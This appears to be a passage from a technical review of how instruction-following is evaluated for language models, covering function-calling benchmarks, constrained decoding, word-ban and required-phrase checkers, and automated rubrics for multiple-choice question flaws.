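Skripko (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models*, tested how well models follow rules that appear only in parameter descriptions. The benchmark, IFEval-FC, uses function calling, in which a model fills in the parameters of a function that other software then runs. A schema defines the parameters, and Skripko added one rule, such as a ban on punctuation, to the description of one parameter.

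Some of the functions came from an existing benchmark, and GPT-5 wrote the rest. GPT-5 also wrote five user requests for each function, without being shown the rule, so that the requests wouldn't already satisfy it. For example, a user may dictate a message full of commas when the function's message parameter allows only two, so the model has to rewrite the message. A checker then tests the parameter's value.

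Skripko lists 19 types of rule for IFEval-FC, many of them adapted from IFEval, but the results cover only 15. The missing types are all-uppercase text, all-lowercase text, postscripts and end phrases. Skripko dropped the rules on upper and lower case because most models already got 90–100% on them. The benchmark has 750 cases, which would give each of the 15 reported types 50 cases. This is consistent with the scores, which are all multiples of 2%.

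No model got above 80%. Skripko concludes that following precise instructions in function calls remains an open problem, although the task is trivial for people. The selection of tasks lowered the scores, because Skripko removed the easy rule types and also the functions for which models easily handled all five requests correctly. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how models handle everyday requests, as with Vasileva's tuned rules.

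Skripko's filter for functions that were ill-posed or too hard was weaker. It discarded a function if a model failed to call it for any of the five requests. This catches a function that doesn't suit its requests, but not an impossible rule or a faulty checker, because the model could call the function every time and still fail the rule every time.

The results for one rule, which required the parameter's value to be valid JSON, look like such a case. Four models never followed it: o4-mini and all three versions of GigaChat, a Russian model. The averages in the last column are calculated from Skripko's scores for the other 14 types.

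| Model | JSON rule | Average of the other 14 types |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 58% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 52.1% |
| GigaChat 2 Max | 0% | 45.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 62% | 34.4% |

o4-mini, the best model on the other rules, got every JSON case wrong, while the weakest model in the table got most of them right. It is unlikely that o4-mini can't write JSON, particularly since it followed a similar rule about Python lists 84% of the time. A function call is itself JSON, so the rule requires a string of JSON inside another JSON object. A model might reasonably supply an object instead of the string, or wrap the string in formatting marks, and a strict parser would reject both. Checking whether either happened would require the raw outputs.

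*When Correct Isn't Usable* reports that with one prompt, none of GPT-4o's outputs were valid JSON because it wrapped every answer in code fences. A more tolerant parser recovered the answers, and 95.7% of them were correct.

The JSON rule also affects the headline result. When each type is weighted equally, o4-mini scores 79.9% overall. Two more correct answers out of 50 on the JSON rule would have raised its score above 80%.

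The other questionable choice in IFEval-FC is a system message that told the models to call a function "no matter what" and never to ask the user for clarification. Skripko added it because the newest Claude models often asked a question when they were uncertain, for instance about whether the user knew the required format. Without the message, those models would have lost points for not calling the function, so it makes the comparison fairer. But asking may well be the better response when a hidden rule forces a change to the user's own words, and Anthropic built AskUserQuestion for such situations.

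Schema enforcement can't explain Claude's scores, because Skripko's paper appeared in September 2025 and Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) announced the feature that November. A developer today could move some of the rules from the description into the schema. A ban on commas, for example, can be written as the pattern `^[^,]*$`, and a model would then pass without having read the rule.

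All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and Skripko found that newer ones did significantly better than older ones, so current models would probably score higher. GPT-5.5 still had trouble with Mao and Chen's nested rules in 2026, so the general difficulty had not disappeared. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) examines whether field names also work as instructions. If they do, calling a field "distractors" instead of "options" could change what a model writes in it.

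### Does forced structure make answers worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?*, a 2024 paper by Tam and colleagues, reported that format restrictions reduced performance on reasoning tasks. Will Kurt of dottxt replied that the decline came from poor prompts and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues reran three of the tasks with Kurt's prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, using JSON objects with a "reasoning" field followed by an "answer" field.

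| Task (% correct) | No engine | XGrammar | Llamacpp | Outlines | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining last letters | 50.7 | 51.2 | 52.0 | 53.3 | 54.0 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 52.6 | 52.7 | 52.6 | 53.0 | 55.9 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 80.1 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 81.6 | 83.8 |

No engine lowered accuracy on any task, but several of the gains were tiny. All the gains came from one small model answering questions with short, fixed answers, which is quite different from writing a quiz question.

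Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, compared more models, 11 in all, with and without constrained decoding and got a less favourable result. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, often improved. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to answer requests, often did worse on tasks where they had to write something, but did about as well as before when they only had to choose a category. Schall and de Melo attributed the loss to the engine pushing models away from the natural language they would otherwise produce and towards structured text to which they assigned lower probability. Adapted prompts and enough worked examples helped.

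Writing a quiz question with an instruction-tuned model belongs to the group that did worse. But quality can drop because the answer has to be in JSON or because an engine blocks some of the model's tokens, and *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026) tries to separate these two causes. In tests on eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, it too found a noticeable gap between output formats, but it attributes most of the gap to differences between the prompts. It also argues that constrained decoding does no harm in theory if the prompt and the expected format stay the same.

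When a model always picks its most probable token, a correct engine doesn't change output that would have been valid anyway, because it never blocks any of the tokens the model picks. The engine does change output that would have been invalid, but software that needs valid JSON would have rejected the original.

This also explains how Schall and de Melo can be right. The mechanism they describe applies to a model that would otherwise have answered in ordinary language, so the expected format changed. When a quiz request already asks for JSON, enforcement should do little harm beyond any that the format itself does.

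The argument weakens if the software can repair small errors. Geng and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model about to write the number 89,000. JSON doesn't allow the comma, so the engine blocks it, and the model might continue with zeros and produce 890000. A tolerant parser could have removed the comma and recovered the right number. The engine's output is valid JSON, so a schema check won't detect that the number is wrong.

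*When Correct Isn't Usable* also found that constrained decoding gave fewer usable correct answers than prompts optimized for the format. The prompt optimization was the paper's own method, and the tests used small models. Still, the result suggests that a better prompt can be an alternative to a constrained decoding engine.

Much of this evidence concerns models that have to reason inside the JSON object. Newer models often reason in a separate passage before they answer, and Anthropic's engine constrains only the final output. A model can then work out the biology and choose its four options in ordinary language before the schema applies. This should remove most of the harm to reasoning, although none of these studies measured the effect on the quality of quiz questions.

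## Forbidden terms and required phrases

Few engines can enforce the ban on "light" while a model writes, so a benchmark usually has to search the finished output for the word. The search takes one line of code, but programmers can write it in several ways, each of which applies a different rule.

### Four ways to search for "light"

These are four common matchers in Python. The function `stem` stands for a stemmer, a program that strips endings such as "-s" and "-ing" from a word.

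```python
"light" in text                                # substring
re.search(r"\blight\b", text)                  # whole word
re.search(r"\blight\b", text, re.IGNORECASE)   # whole word, any case
"light" in [stem(w) for w in re.findall(r"[a-z]+", text.lower())]   # stem
```

In the table, "fail" means that the matcher finds the banned word and the output fails the rule.

| Text | Substring | Whole word | Whole word, any case | Stem |
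|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunlight | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Light | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| lights | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| light-dependent | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| illumination | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

No two matchers give the same results on all five texts, and the right choice depends on the purpose of the ban. A teacher who doesn't want the stem to give away the answer would want "sunlight" to fail, and only the substring search rejects it. But that search would also reject a stem containing "slightly" or "flight". Wang's *Word boundary*, a programming lesson from Imperial College London, gives the example of a search for "red" that also finds "hundred" and "reddit".

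Existing checkers differ in the same way. The unit tests for IFEval's code, published by Google Research (2024), show that it matches whole words and ignores case. A text containing "transformer" passes a ban on "TRANSFORM", while "power" breaks a ban on "POWER". The multilingual benchmark *MaXIFE* (2025) also counts other forms of a word, so "cats" breaks a ban on "cat". (It deducts points instead of failing the output. One forbidden word gives a score of 0.7, two give 0.1, and three or more give zero.) The software company DataRobot documents a checker that uses a plain substring search and ignores case. A quiz question that mentions "lights" would therefore pass a ban on "light" under IFEval but fail it under the other two.

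Hyphens are a particular problem for this topic because biologists call the first stage of photosynthesis the light-dependent reactions. All four matchers above find "light" in that term, because the substring search ignores word boundaries and the other three treat the hyphen as the end of a word. The privacy benchmark *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) keeps hyphenated words whole, so a ban that used its method would allow "light-dependent". Even the longer version of the photosynthesis request, which bans "light" as a separate word, leaves it unclear whether "light-dependent" is allowed. The simplest solution is to list the banned forms in the prompt, for example "light", "lights", "sunlight" and "light-dependent", and have the checker search for exactly those.

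Formatting can also prevent a match. Python's `\b` treats an underscore as part of a word, so the third matcher misses `_light_`, which is Markdown for "light" in italics.

No matcher in the table catches "illumination". A programmer could add it to the list, but a model could still write "photons", "brightness" or "the sun's rays". Only a person or an LLM judge can cover all of these, because it requires judging meaning. That check would also enforce a different rule. A model that replaces "light" with "illumination" has followed the instruction "do not use the word", so failing it would be a false rejection. If the teacher wants the question to avoid the idea of light, the prompt has to state that. Phrase bans have the same gap, since "all of these" passes a ban on the option "all of the above".

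### Required phrases

Suppose the quiz request adds a "feedback" field that must contain the phrase "Now it's your turn." A checker might look for it anywhere in the field, only at the start or only at the end. The last column of the table is for a checker that looks at the end after straightening curly quotation marks and apostrophes and turning line breaks into spaces.

| Feedback | Anywhere | Start | End | End, cleaned |
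|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good work. Now it's your turn. | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Good work. Now it's your turn! | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Good work. Now it’s your turn. (curly apostrophe) | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Good work. Now it's [line break] your turn. | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Now it's your turn. Good luck. | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Now it's your turn. Now it's your turn. | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
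| I won't write "Now it's your turn." here. | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Cleaning quotation marks and line breaks does little harm because most readers would never notice the difference. The exclamation mark does change the phrase, so if a benchmark accepts it, the prompt should include that rule.

In the last row, the model refuses to write the phrase but passes the "anywhere" test by quoting it. Requiring a position catches this refusal, but not every response that only reports the phrase. In one of Google's unit tests, the required end phrase is "This is the end." and the response finishes "I am required to say that this is the end." The expected result is a pass, even though the phrase is reported and in lower case. The checker for opening phrases is stricter and rejects "my response is" in the middle of a sentence. The postscript checker accepts "P. S." with a space where the rule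 requires "P.S."

The result of a rule that counts occurrences also depends on the matcher. In the text "Light enters the leaf. Sunlight is light.", a case-insensitive search finds "light" three times as a substring and twice as a whole word, while a case-sensitive search for the whole word finds it once. A sample IFBench item in the documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, requires five keywords to appear once, twice, three, five and seven times, respectively. The keyword required seven times is "paradox", so the score could depend on whether "paradoxes" counts. It is also unclear whether "once" in the request rules out a second use.

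With JSON, the checker should search the parsed values, not the raw text. Raw JSON puts a backslash before each quotation mark inside a string, so a search for a required phrase that contains quotation marks would miss it in a correct output. A search of the raw text would also fail every correct output if a rule bans the word "answer" and a required field has that name.

Using the same broad matcher for forbidden terms and required phrases, as DataRobot does, makes bans harder to follow and requirements easier to meet. Under a substring search, for example, "sunlight" breaks a ban on "light" and satisfies a rule that requires it.

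### Models playing Taboo

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a target word without using the forbidden words on a card, and the others try to guess it. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave 194 cards from the Italian edition to two small open models, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b. They ran gpt-oss-20b with and without reasoning.

Each model first described every target in up to 30 words without seeing the forbidden words, as a baseline. It then received the same request with the forbidden words and an instruction to avoid them and any word with the same root. The checker used a stemmer and a lemmatizer to distinguish exact uses of a forbidden word from related forms.

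| Model | Ban stated? | Clean | Exact word used | Only a related form used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | No | 34.0% | 52.1% | 12.3% |
| | Yes | 91.2% | 2.6% | 4.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | No | 24.7% | 55.2% | 14.9% |
| | Yes | 72.2% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | No | 34.0% | 45.9% | 17.5% |
| | Yes | 97.4% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

(The rows don't add up to 100% because a description also had to avoid the target word to count as clean, and some had more than one fault.)

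The ban worked well for Gemma and for gpt-oss-20b with reasoning. Gemma still broke the rule in 14 descriptions, and a whole-word checker would have missed 9 of them because they used only related forms of the banned words. Exact uses had been far more common without the ban. People have the same weakness, since 97.4% of 39 spontaneous descriptions by volunteers avoided the exact words but only 82.1% also avoided related forms.

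Candussio and colleagues write that gpt-oss-20b's only violations with reasoning were related forms, and they suggest that reasoning is less reliable at suppressing those. Their results table doesn't support this, because it shows exact violations in 1.0% of descriptions (two cards) and related forms alone in 0.5% (one card).

The benefit of reasoning is also less certain than the rise from 72.2% to 97.4% suggests. Only the runs with reasoning used a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to repeat tokens. Common software also applies this penalty to tokens in the prompt, and the prompts here included the forbidden words. If the study's software did so, the penalty would have directly discouraged the model from using those words.

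### Does naming a word prompt its use?

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested whether naming a word in order to ban it makes a model more likely to use it, much as people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 2,500 prompts that each had one natural single-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana measured the probability of that answer without a ban, then banned the word and sampled 16 answers to each prompt.

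The model broke the ban in 5% of answers when the word's unbanned probability was below 20%, and in 44% when it was 80% or higher. Rana fitted this curve, where $P_0$ is the unbanned probability:

$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)}}$$

The predicted violation rate is about 5% for a forbidden word that the model would almost never use and about 45% for one that it would almost always use. Average rates follow the predicted curve closely, but individual prompts vary widely around it.

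To look for a priming effect, Rana compared the forbidden word's probability with and without the ban. The ban raised the probability in 27% of the prompts where the model's most probable answer broke the rule, in 13% of those where it didn't, and in about one in six overall. In most of the failures, the ban lowered the probability too little or hardly changed it.

In the 62 clearest cases of priming, the word was unlikely without a ban, but the model gave it as its answer once the ban named it. Rana notes that some of the rise in probability is built into this comparison, because a failure requires the word to be probable under the ban. Rana also advises using a ban that doesn't name the word but didn't test one, so that advice is still a guess. The one-word limit also meant that the model had to give up the natural answer altogether to obey the ban, while a quiz question leaves plenty of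 room to rephrase.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) report a stronger effect in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. They gave nine open models about 5,000 prompts that banned a word with "do not mention", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the probability that the banned word would come next. This probability was higher soon after the ban than after a long stretch of text, except in gpt-oss-20b, where the effect was minimal or reversed.

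This evidence is weaker than it looks. The study mainly compares a recent ban with a distant one, rather than a ban with no ban, so part of the effect may come from the recent mention of the word. Several models were also very small or were not trained to follow instructions, and the study measured probabilities rather than the text the models wrote.

The Taboo results are the better guide to whether bans work overall. Naming the forbidden words cut Gemma's exact uses from 52.1% to 2.6%. A benchmark should still name the forbidden words in its prompts, even though this can backfire on some of them, because otherwise the checker would be testing a rule that the model hadn't seen.

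Negative wording may itself reduce compliance, even when it names no forbidden word. When Zhan and colleagues rephrased their word-count rule as an avoidance or exclusion, such as "Use no word count except N", compliance fell from about 49% by 12.2 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on the wording.

### Empty answers and pasted words

An empty output satisfies every rule that forbids a term. A model can satisfy a rule that requires a phrase by inserting the phrase once, anywhere in the output. A response can therefore pass either kind of rule without addressing the task.

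IFEval has a partial safeguard against the first problem. Its scoring code, also from Google Research (2024), fails a blank response on every rule, bans included. But a refusal such as "I can't help with that" isn't blank, and neither is this object:

```json
{"stem": "", "options": [], "answer": ""}
```

The output parses, has all three fields and doesn't contain "light". A model could similarly satisfy a required-phrase rule by pasting the phrase where it serves no purpose, as in the stem "What do plants make? Now it's your turn."

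Longer answers are also more likely to break a ban on a word by chance, and more likely to include a required one. Suppose 10% of the sentences a model writes about photosynthesis contain "light", independently of each other. A model that wasn't told about a ban on the word would pass it 90% of the time with a one-sentence answer and 35% of the time with a ten-sentence answer (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If the word were required instead, the pass rates would be 10% and 65%. A quiz question is short, so a model can easily pass a ban by chance.

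The baseline in the Taboo study shows how to correct for this. A benchmark can run each prompt a second time without the ban and apply the same checker. If the banned word appears in a share $v_{\text{free}}$ of the outputs without the ban and $v_{\text{ban}}$ with it, then

$$\text{share of violations removed} = 1 - \frac{v_{\text{ban}}}{v_{\text{free}}}.$$

Suppose one model uses "light" in 60% of its questions without the ban and in 5% with it, while another uses it in 5% either way. Both would score 95% on the ban, even though it reduced the first model's use of the word by 92% and did not change the second's.

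In the Taboo study, the ban removed 89% of violations for Gemma, 65% for gpt-oss-20b without reasoning and 98% for gpt-oss-20b with reasoning, counting both exact and related forms of the forbidden terms. A ban on "volcano" in a question about photosynthesis would have a baseline near zero, because models would rarely use the word anyway, so a perfect score would be meaningless. Measuring the baseline is also useful for required phrases. "Which of the following" would probably be a poor choice, because so many multiple-choice questions already open that way.

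A high baseline makes a ban harder to pass by chance, but an empty object would still pass, so the task must also require the idea behind the banned word. *IWIBench* (2026), a benchmark for edits to a model's weights, includes a test that suppresses "dog" and its variants but still requires the model to identify a barking domestic animal, for instance as a "canine". A model that writes "equine" avoids the banned word but fails a separate logic test, because a Golden Retriever isn't a kind of horse.

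Taboo includes such a test, because a description is useful only if someone can guess the target from it. Eight volunteers guessed correctly from 23% of the descriptions that models wrote after being told the forbidden words, compared with 85% of those that other people wrote with time to think. When the software blocked the forbidden words during generation, the figure for models rose to 38%. The samples are small, but they suggest that models can have a high compliance rate and still write descriptions that don't help people guess the target.

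For the quiz, the model could be asked to write a question whose correct answer is the energy source for photosynthesis, without using the word "light". It would then have to put something like "solar radiation" or "photons" in the "answer" field. A checker could compare that field with a list of accepted terms, but it would reject a good term missing from the list. A rule can also specify where a required word must appear. For example, "chlorophyll" might have to be both the value of "answer" and one of the options, so pasting it into the stem wouldn't be enough.

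Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, designed a score for training models that combines checkers with judgements of quality. It has three parts: the share of checkers passed, an LLM judge's score on a list of criteria written for that prompt, and a judge's overall rating. With equal weights, the empty quiz object would get a third of the full score for passing its checkers, even if the judge gave it zero. A stricter benchmark could count the rules only when the output also does the task, so the empty object would score zero.

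## Rules for multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice question can contain every required phrase, avoid every banned word and still be useless because two of its options are correct. Benchmarks can therefore also include rules about the options. Code can check some of these rules exactly and others approximately, but some require knowledge of the subject.

| Rule | Can code decide it? |
|---|---|
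| Exactly four options | Yes |
| No duplicate options | Yes, if only identical text counts |
| The answer matches one of the options | Yes |
| No "all of the above" | Approximately |
| Options of similar length | Approximately |
| No absolute terms such as "always" or "never" | Approximately |
| Exactly one correct option | No |
| Plausible distractors | No |

The exact rules take one line each:

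```python
options = [o.strip() for o in q["options"]]

len(options) == 4                         # exactly four options
len(set(options)) == len(options)         # no duplicates
options.count(q["answer"].strip()) == 1   # the answer is one of the options
```

This code is case-sensitive, which matters in some subjects. If a genetics question had the options "AA", "Aa" and "aa", a checker that ignored case would treat all three as duplicates. Counting the options does not test the model if the provider already enforces `minItems` and `maxItems`.

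The duplicate test compares only text, so it would pass a question that offers both "Carbon dioxide" and "CO₂". *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the widely used test MMLU with distractors written by language models. The question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", but the distractor "does not change" is also correct. The LLM judges in *BenchMarker* flagged 22% of the MMLU-Pro questions they examined for having more than one correct option, compared with 10% for MMLU.

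### The item-writing rubric

Education researchers call a known defect in a multiple-choice question an item-writing flaw. Automated checks mostly use a list of 19 flaws from Tarrant and colleagues' 2006 study of nursing exams. The table follows the version in *Assessing the Quality of Multiple-Choice Questions Using GPT-4 and Rule-Based Methods* (Moore, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023).

| Flaw | What is wrong |
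|---|---|
| Longest option correct | The extra detail gives the answer away |
| "All of the above" | Students can guess it from partial knowledge |
| "None of the above" | It only tests whether students can recognize wrong answers |
| Absolute terms | Students know that options with "always" or "never" are usually false |
| Vague terms | People rarely agree on what "frequently" means |
| Negative stem | "Which is not…" can confuse students and is less likely to test something important |
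| Implausible distractors | A good question needs distractors that could be right |
| More than one correct option | There should be a single best answer |
| Combined options | Students must choose between combinations such as "A and B only" |
| Convergence cues | The options mix the same few components, which can point to the key |
| Word repeats | The stem and the key share a word |
| Logical cues | Other clues link the stem to the key |
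| Grammatical cues | Some options don't fit the stem's grammar |
| True/false question | The options are a series of true/false statements |
| Fill in the blank | The stem has a gap that an option must fill |
| Unfocused stem | The question makes no sense without the options |
| Unclear language | The stem or an option is ambiguous |
| Gratuitous information | The stem includes details that nobody needs to answer it |
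| Lost sequence | Numbers or dates are out of order |

Many of these flaws help students guess the answer without knowing the subject, while others mislead students who do know it. By the usual standard, a question is acceptable if it has no more than one flaw. Moore and colleagues cite an earlier study in which nearly half of more than 2,000 questions failed this standard.

The rubric doesn't cover the number of options, duplicate options or whether the answer is in the list, presumably because a person would notice errors in these at once. It therefore omits most of the rules that code handles best.

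Different versions of the rubric are also called "the 19-rule rubric." Balepur and colleagues have no rule against true/false questions but require the stem to state the whole problem. They also require all options to be similar in length and detail, whereas Moore and colleagues check only whether the correct option is the longest. Two programs that apply the rubric can therefore give different results for the same question even if neither has a bug.

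### Bans on "all of the above" and "always"

A ban on the string "all of the above" misses "all of these", which Balepur and colleagues list as a violation of the same rule. A programmer can instead compare the whole option with a short list of phrases:

```python
"all of the above" in option.lower()       # string search

banned = {"all of the above", "all of these", "all the above"}
option.lower().strip(" .") in banned       # whole option
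```

In the table, "fail" means that the checker rejects the option.

| Option | String search | Whole option | Breaks the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the above | Fail | Fail | Yes |
| All of these | Pass | Fail | Yes |
| Every answer is correct | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| All of the above-ground parts | Fail | Pass | No |

The last option would be reasonable in a question about which parts of a plant can photosynthesize, but the string search rejects it because it contains the banned phrase. Comparing whole options avoids this error but still misses any wording that isn't on the list.

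The rule against absolute terms is harder to check because it has an exception. Balepur and colleagues allow an absolute term if the statement really is absolute, as in "Water always contains hydrogen". A search for "always" would reject that statement. It would also miss their own example of a violation, the option "nothing will happen" in a question about rising temperatures and islands. The toolkit SAQUET, which Moore, Costello and colleagues (2024) present in *An Automatic Question Usability Evaluation Toolkit*, first searches for such words and then asks GPT-4 to consider the context. Its developers found that a word like "impossible" could not be judged without context.

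### Options of similar length

Suppose a rule requires each option's length to be within 15% of the average, and a model writes options of 28, 30, 29 and 45 characters. The 28-character option fails if the checker uses the mean (33 characters) but passes if it uses the median (29.5). The 45-character option fails either way.

| Length | Within 15% of the mean (28.05 to 37.95) | Within 15% of the median (25.08 to 33.93) |
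|---|---|---|
| 28 | Fail | Pass |
| 30 | Pass | Pass |
| 29 | Pass | Pass |
| 45 | Fail | Fail |

The long option raises the mean so much that the shortest option also fails, by 0.05 characters. One unusual value barely changes the median, so a rule based on the median fails only the long option.

The question fails under both the mean and the median, because every option has to pass. But if the longest option had 34 or 35 characters, the question would pass under the mean and fail under the median.

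Neither version checks which option is correct. If the 45-character option is a distractor, its length doesn't reveal the answer and may mislead students who guess. The rubric's "longest option correct" flaw applies only when the key is the longest option, but it also needs a threshold. While testing SAQUET, Moore and colleagues found that their human raters had used two different thresholds. For chemistry and statistics questions, the raters flagged a key only if the next-longest option was less than about 80% as long. For the other subjects, one extra character was enough. Under that stricter rule, a true/false question has the flaw whenever the answer is "False", because "False" is one letter longer than "True". Moore and colleagues had to correct these labels by hand.

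Quiz-software companies have written their own versions. Bialik and Cummings, in *Improving Multiple Choice Questions Using Synthetic Data*, describe the rules behind a product called QuestionWell. Besides a length rule, they ban absolute terms, fill-in-the-blank stems, true/false questions, and "all of the above" or "none of the above". If $L_c$ is the length of the correct option and $L_d$ that of the longest distractor, their length rule flags a question when

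$$\frac{L_c}{L_d} \ge 1.2 \quad\text{and}\quad L_c - L_d \ge 5.$$

The second condition keeps the rule from flagging questions with very short options. For example, "False" is 25% longer than "True", but only by one character.

It does flag the earlier question about the gas that photosynthesis consumes, even though that question passed every checker for the original request. "Carbon dioxide" has 14 characters and the longest distractor, "Nitrogen", has 8. A model could even out the lengths by writing "CO₂", "O₂", "N₂" and "He", but the question would then also test whether students know chemical formulas.

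A single question with a long key proves little, because one of the options has to be the longest. With four options of different lengths, the key will be the longest in a quarter of questions by chance. The raters who used the strict reading flagged 51 of 171 questions, or 30%, which isn't far above chance, although the number of options varied from two to five. A benchmark can measure this better by generating many questions and comparing how often the key is longest with the rate expected by chance. If the longest option is right 60% of the time, a student who always chooses it will do much better than one who guesses at random.

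### How well programs apply the rubric

In the 2023 study, two experts applied the rubric to 200 questions that students had written in chemistry, biochemistry, statistics and a course on collaboration. Moore and colleagues then compared two automated methods with the experts' verdicts. The first was a script with a separate test for each flaw, using string comparisons for the simple flaws and language models for some of the harder ones. The second prompted GPT-4 with a question and the definition of one flaw at a time.

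The script agreed with the experts on 91% of the 3,800 verdicts, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 79%. The 91% counts all matching verdicts, including the many where the experts found no flaw, though the paper's abstract presents it as the share of flaws the script detected. The experts found only 323 flaws, so a program that passed every question on every rule would have agreed with them on 91.5% of the verdicts, slightly more than the script did.

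The results for single flaws are more informative. Moore and colleagues report them as F1 scores, which combine how many of a program's flags are correct with how many of the flaws it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct flags}}{\text{program's flags} + \text{experts' flags}}$$

The table uses this formula to work back to the number of correct flags, which appears in brackets.

| Flaw | Experts' flags | Script's flags (correct) | GPT-4's flags (correct) |
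|---|---|---|---|
| Longest option correct | 19 | 20 (18) | 36 (7) |
| "None of the above" | 12 | 13 (11) | 11 (7) |
| "All of the above" | 8 | 1 (1) | 7 (6) |
| Negative stem | 16 | 24 (15) | 23 (16) |
| Absolute terms | 15 | 37 (11) | 17 (6) |
| Implausible distractors | 46 | 45 (29) | 79 (28) |
| More than one correct option | 4 | 47 (3) | 57 (2) |

The script was much better than GPT-4 at comparing lengths, but it missed seven of the eight "all of the above" options. Moore and colleagues don't explain why, though they note that keyword matching can miss "none of the above" if an option has a spelling mistake or extra words. By contrast, GPT-4 sometimes treated an option as "none of the above" when it only meant something similar.

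Both methods were nearly useless for finding questions with more than one correct option. The script prompted GPT-4 to answer each question, and Moore and colleagues suggest that bad grammar and unfamiliar names may have caused errors in its answers.

SAQUET improved on the script with longer keyword lists, a step that reduces words to their dictionary forms, and a second check by GPT-4 for six of the flaws. It also needed exceptions for particular subjects, such as programming, where questions often contain underscores that the fill-in-the-blank test wrongly counted as gaps. On 271 questions from five subjects, SAQUET found all six "all of the above" options, with one false positive. But it flagged 64 questions for having more than one correct option, while the human raters flagged 12.

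SAQUET's overall agreement with the raters was 94.1%, but a tool that passed everything would have reached 93.1%. When SAQUET sorted questions into acceptable and unacceptable, it agreed with the raters on 75% of them. Moore and colleagues prefer a tool that is too strict, so that fewer bad questions reach students. In a benchmark, however, each wrong flag lowers the score of a model that followed the rule.

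BenchMarker uses an LLM judge for each of the 19 rules. Each judge receives the rule's definition and six examples, three of them flawed. Balepur and colleagues tested 23 models as judges on 3,419 human verdicts about questions from AI benchmarks and 4,123 about questions from higher education, and ran SAQUET on the same material. Besides accuracy, they report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

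$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a program that passes everything gets 0.

| Program | Benchmark questions: accuracy | Benchmark questions: kappa | Education questions: accuracy | Education questions: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 0.53 | 86% | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 81% | 0.50 | 87% | 0.30 |
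| SAQUET | 78% | 0.28 | 93% | 0.48 |
| Pass everything | 74% | 0 | 93% | 0 |

The best judges clearly beat SAQUET on benchmark questions, but SAQUET did better on education questions. The education comparison favours SAQUET because its developers had optimized it on that kind of question. Even on those questions, its accuracy was no higher than if it had passed every question, though its kappa shows that it did find flaws.

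Balepur and colleagues report agreement on each rule for one judge, the open model Command R. Kappa was 0.94 for "none of the above", 0.82 for "all of the above" and 0.74 for the order of numbers. It fell to 0.40 for plausible distractors, 0.26 for a single best answer and 0.09 for convergence cues. Other judges did better overall, and BenchMarker uses the most reliable one for each rule, so the toolkit performs better than these figures suggest.

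Command R also did poorly on the rule about similar lengths (0.34), although code can measure length without error. Some of the disagreement may arise because "similar length and detail" can be read in different ways. But in 2023 GPT-4 wrongly raised the longest-option flag 29 times, which suggests that models are also bad at measuring length. Shergadwala's advice to use code wherever it can decide therefore applies to lengths and numerical order too.

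### Do models follow these rules when asked?

None of the studies cited here measures separately whether models follow rules about answer options, so they can't show how often a current model writes "all of the above" after a prompt forbids it, or gives four options when the prompt asks for five. Several studies of question generation come close to measuring this.

*KLEAR* (Kim, Kang et al., 2026) used GPT-5.5 to write Korean exam questions. The instructions required each question to have four or five options in parallel form, with each distractor representing an identifiable error. Each question also had to use only a given set of facts and reach a set level of difficulty in applying them. GPT-5.5 then audited the drafts against eleven criteria. Only 627 of 1,964 drafts (31.9%) passed all eleven before any revision.

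That figure partly reflects strict scoring, since a draft had to meet all eleven criteria and the auditor's answer of "uncertain" counted as a failure. If a draft had a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, only about 31% of drafts would meet all eleven (0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31). More importantly, many of the criteria concern the validity of the question and the knowledge it requires, so the result isn't a failure rate for option rules. The audit also wasn't reliable enough to replace people. Of the 301 drafts that passed the automated stage and went to human annotators, 49 did not pass at the first attempt.

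Balepur and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Qwen 235B could correct questions from the benchmark TruthfulQA when given a list of the flaws BenchMarker had detected.

| Model | Two or more flaws, before | Two or more flaws, after | No flaws, after | At least one new flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 64% | 26% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet | 97% | 64% | 32% | 68% |
| Qwen 235B | 97% | 68% | 26% | 62% |

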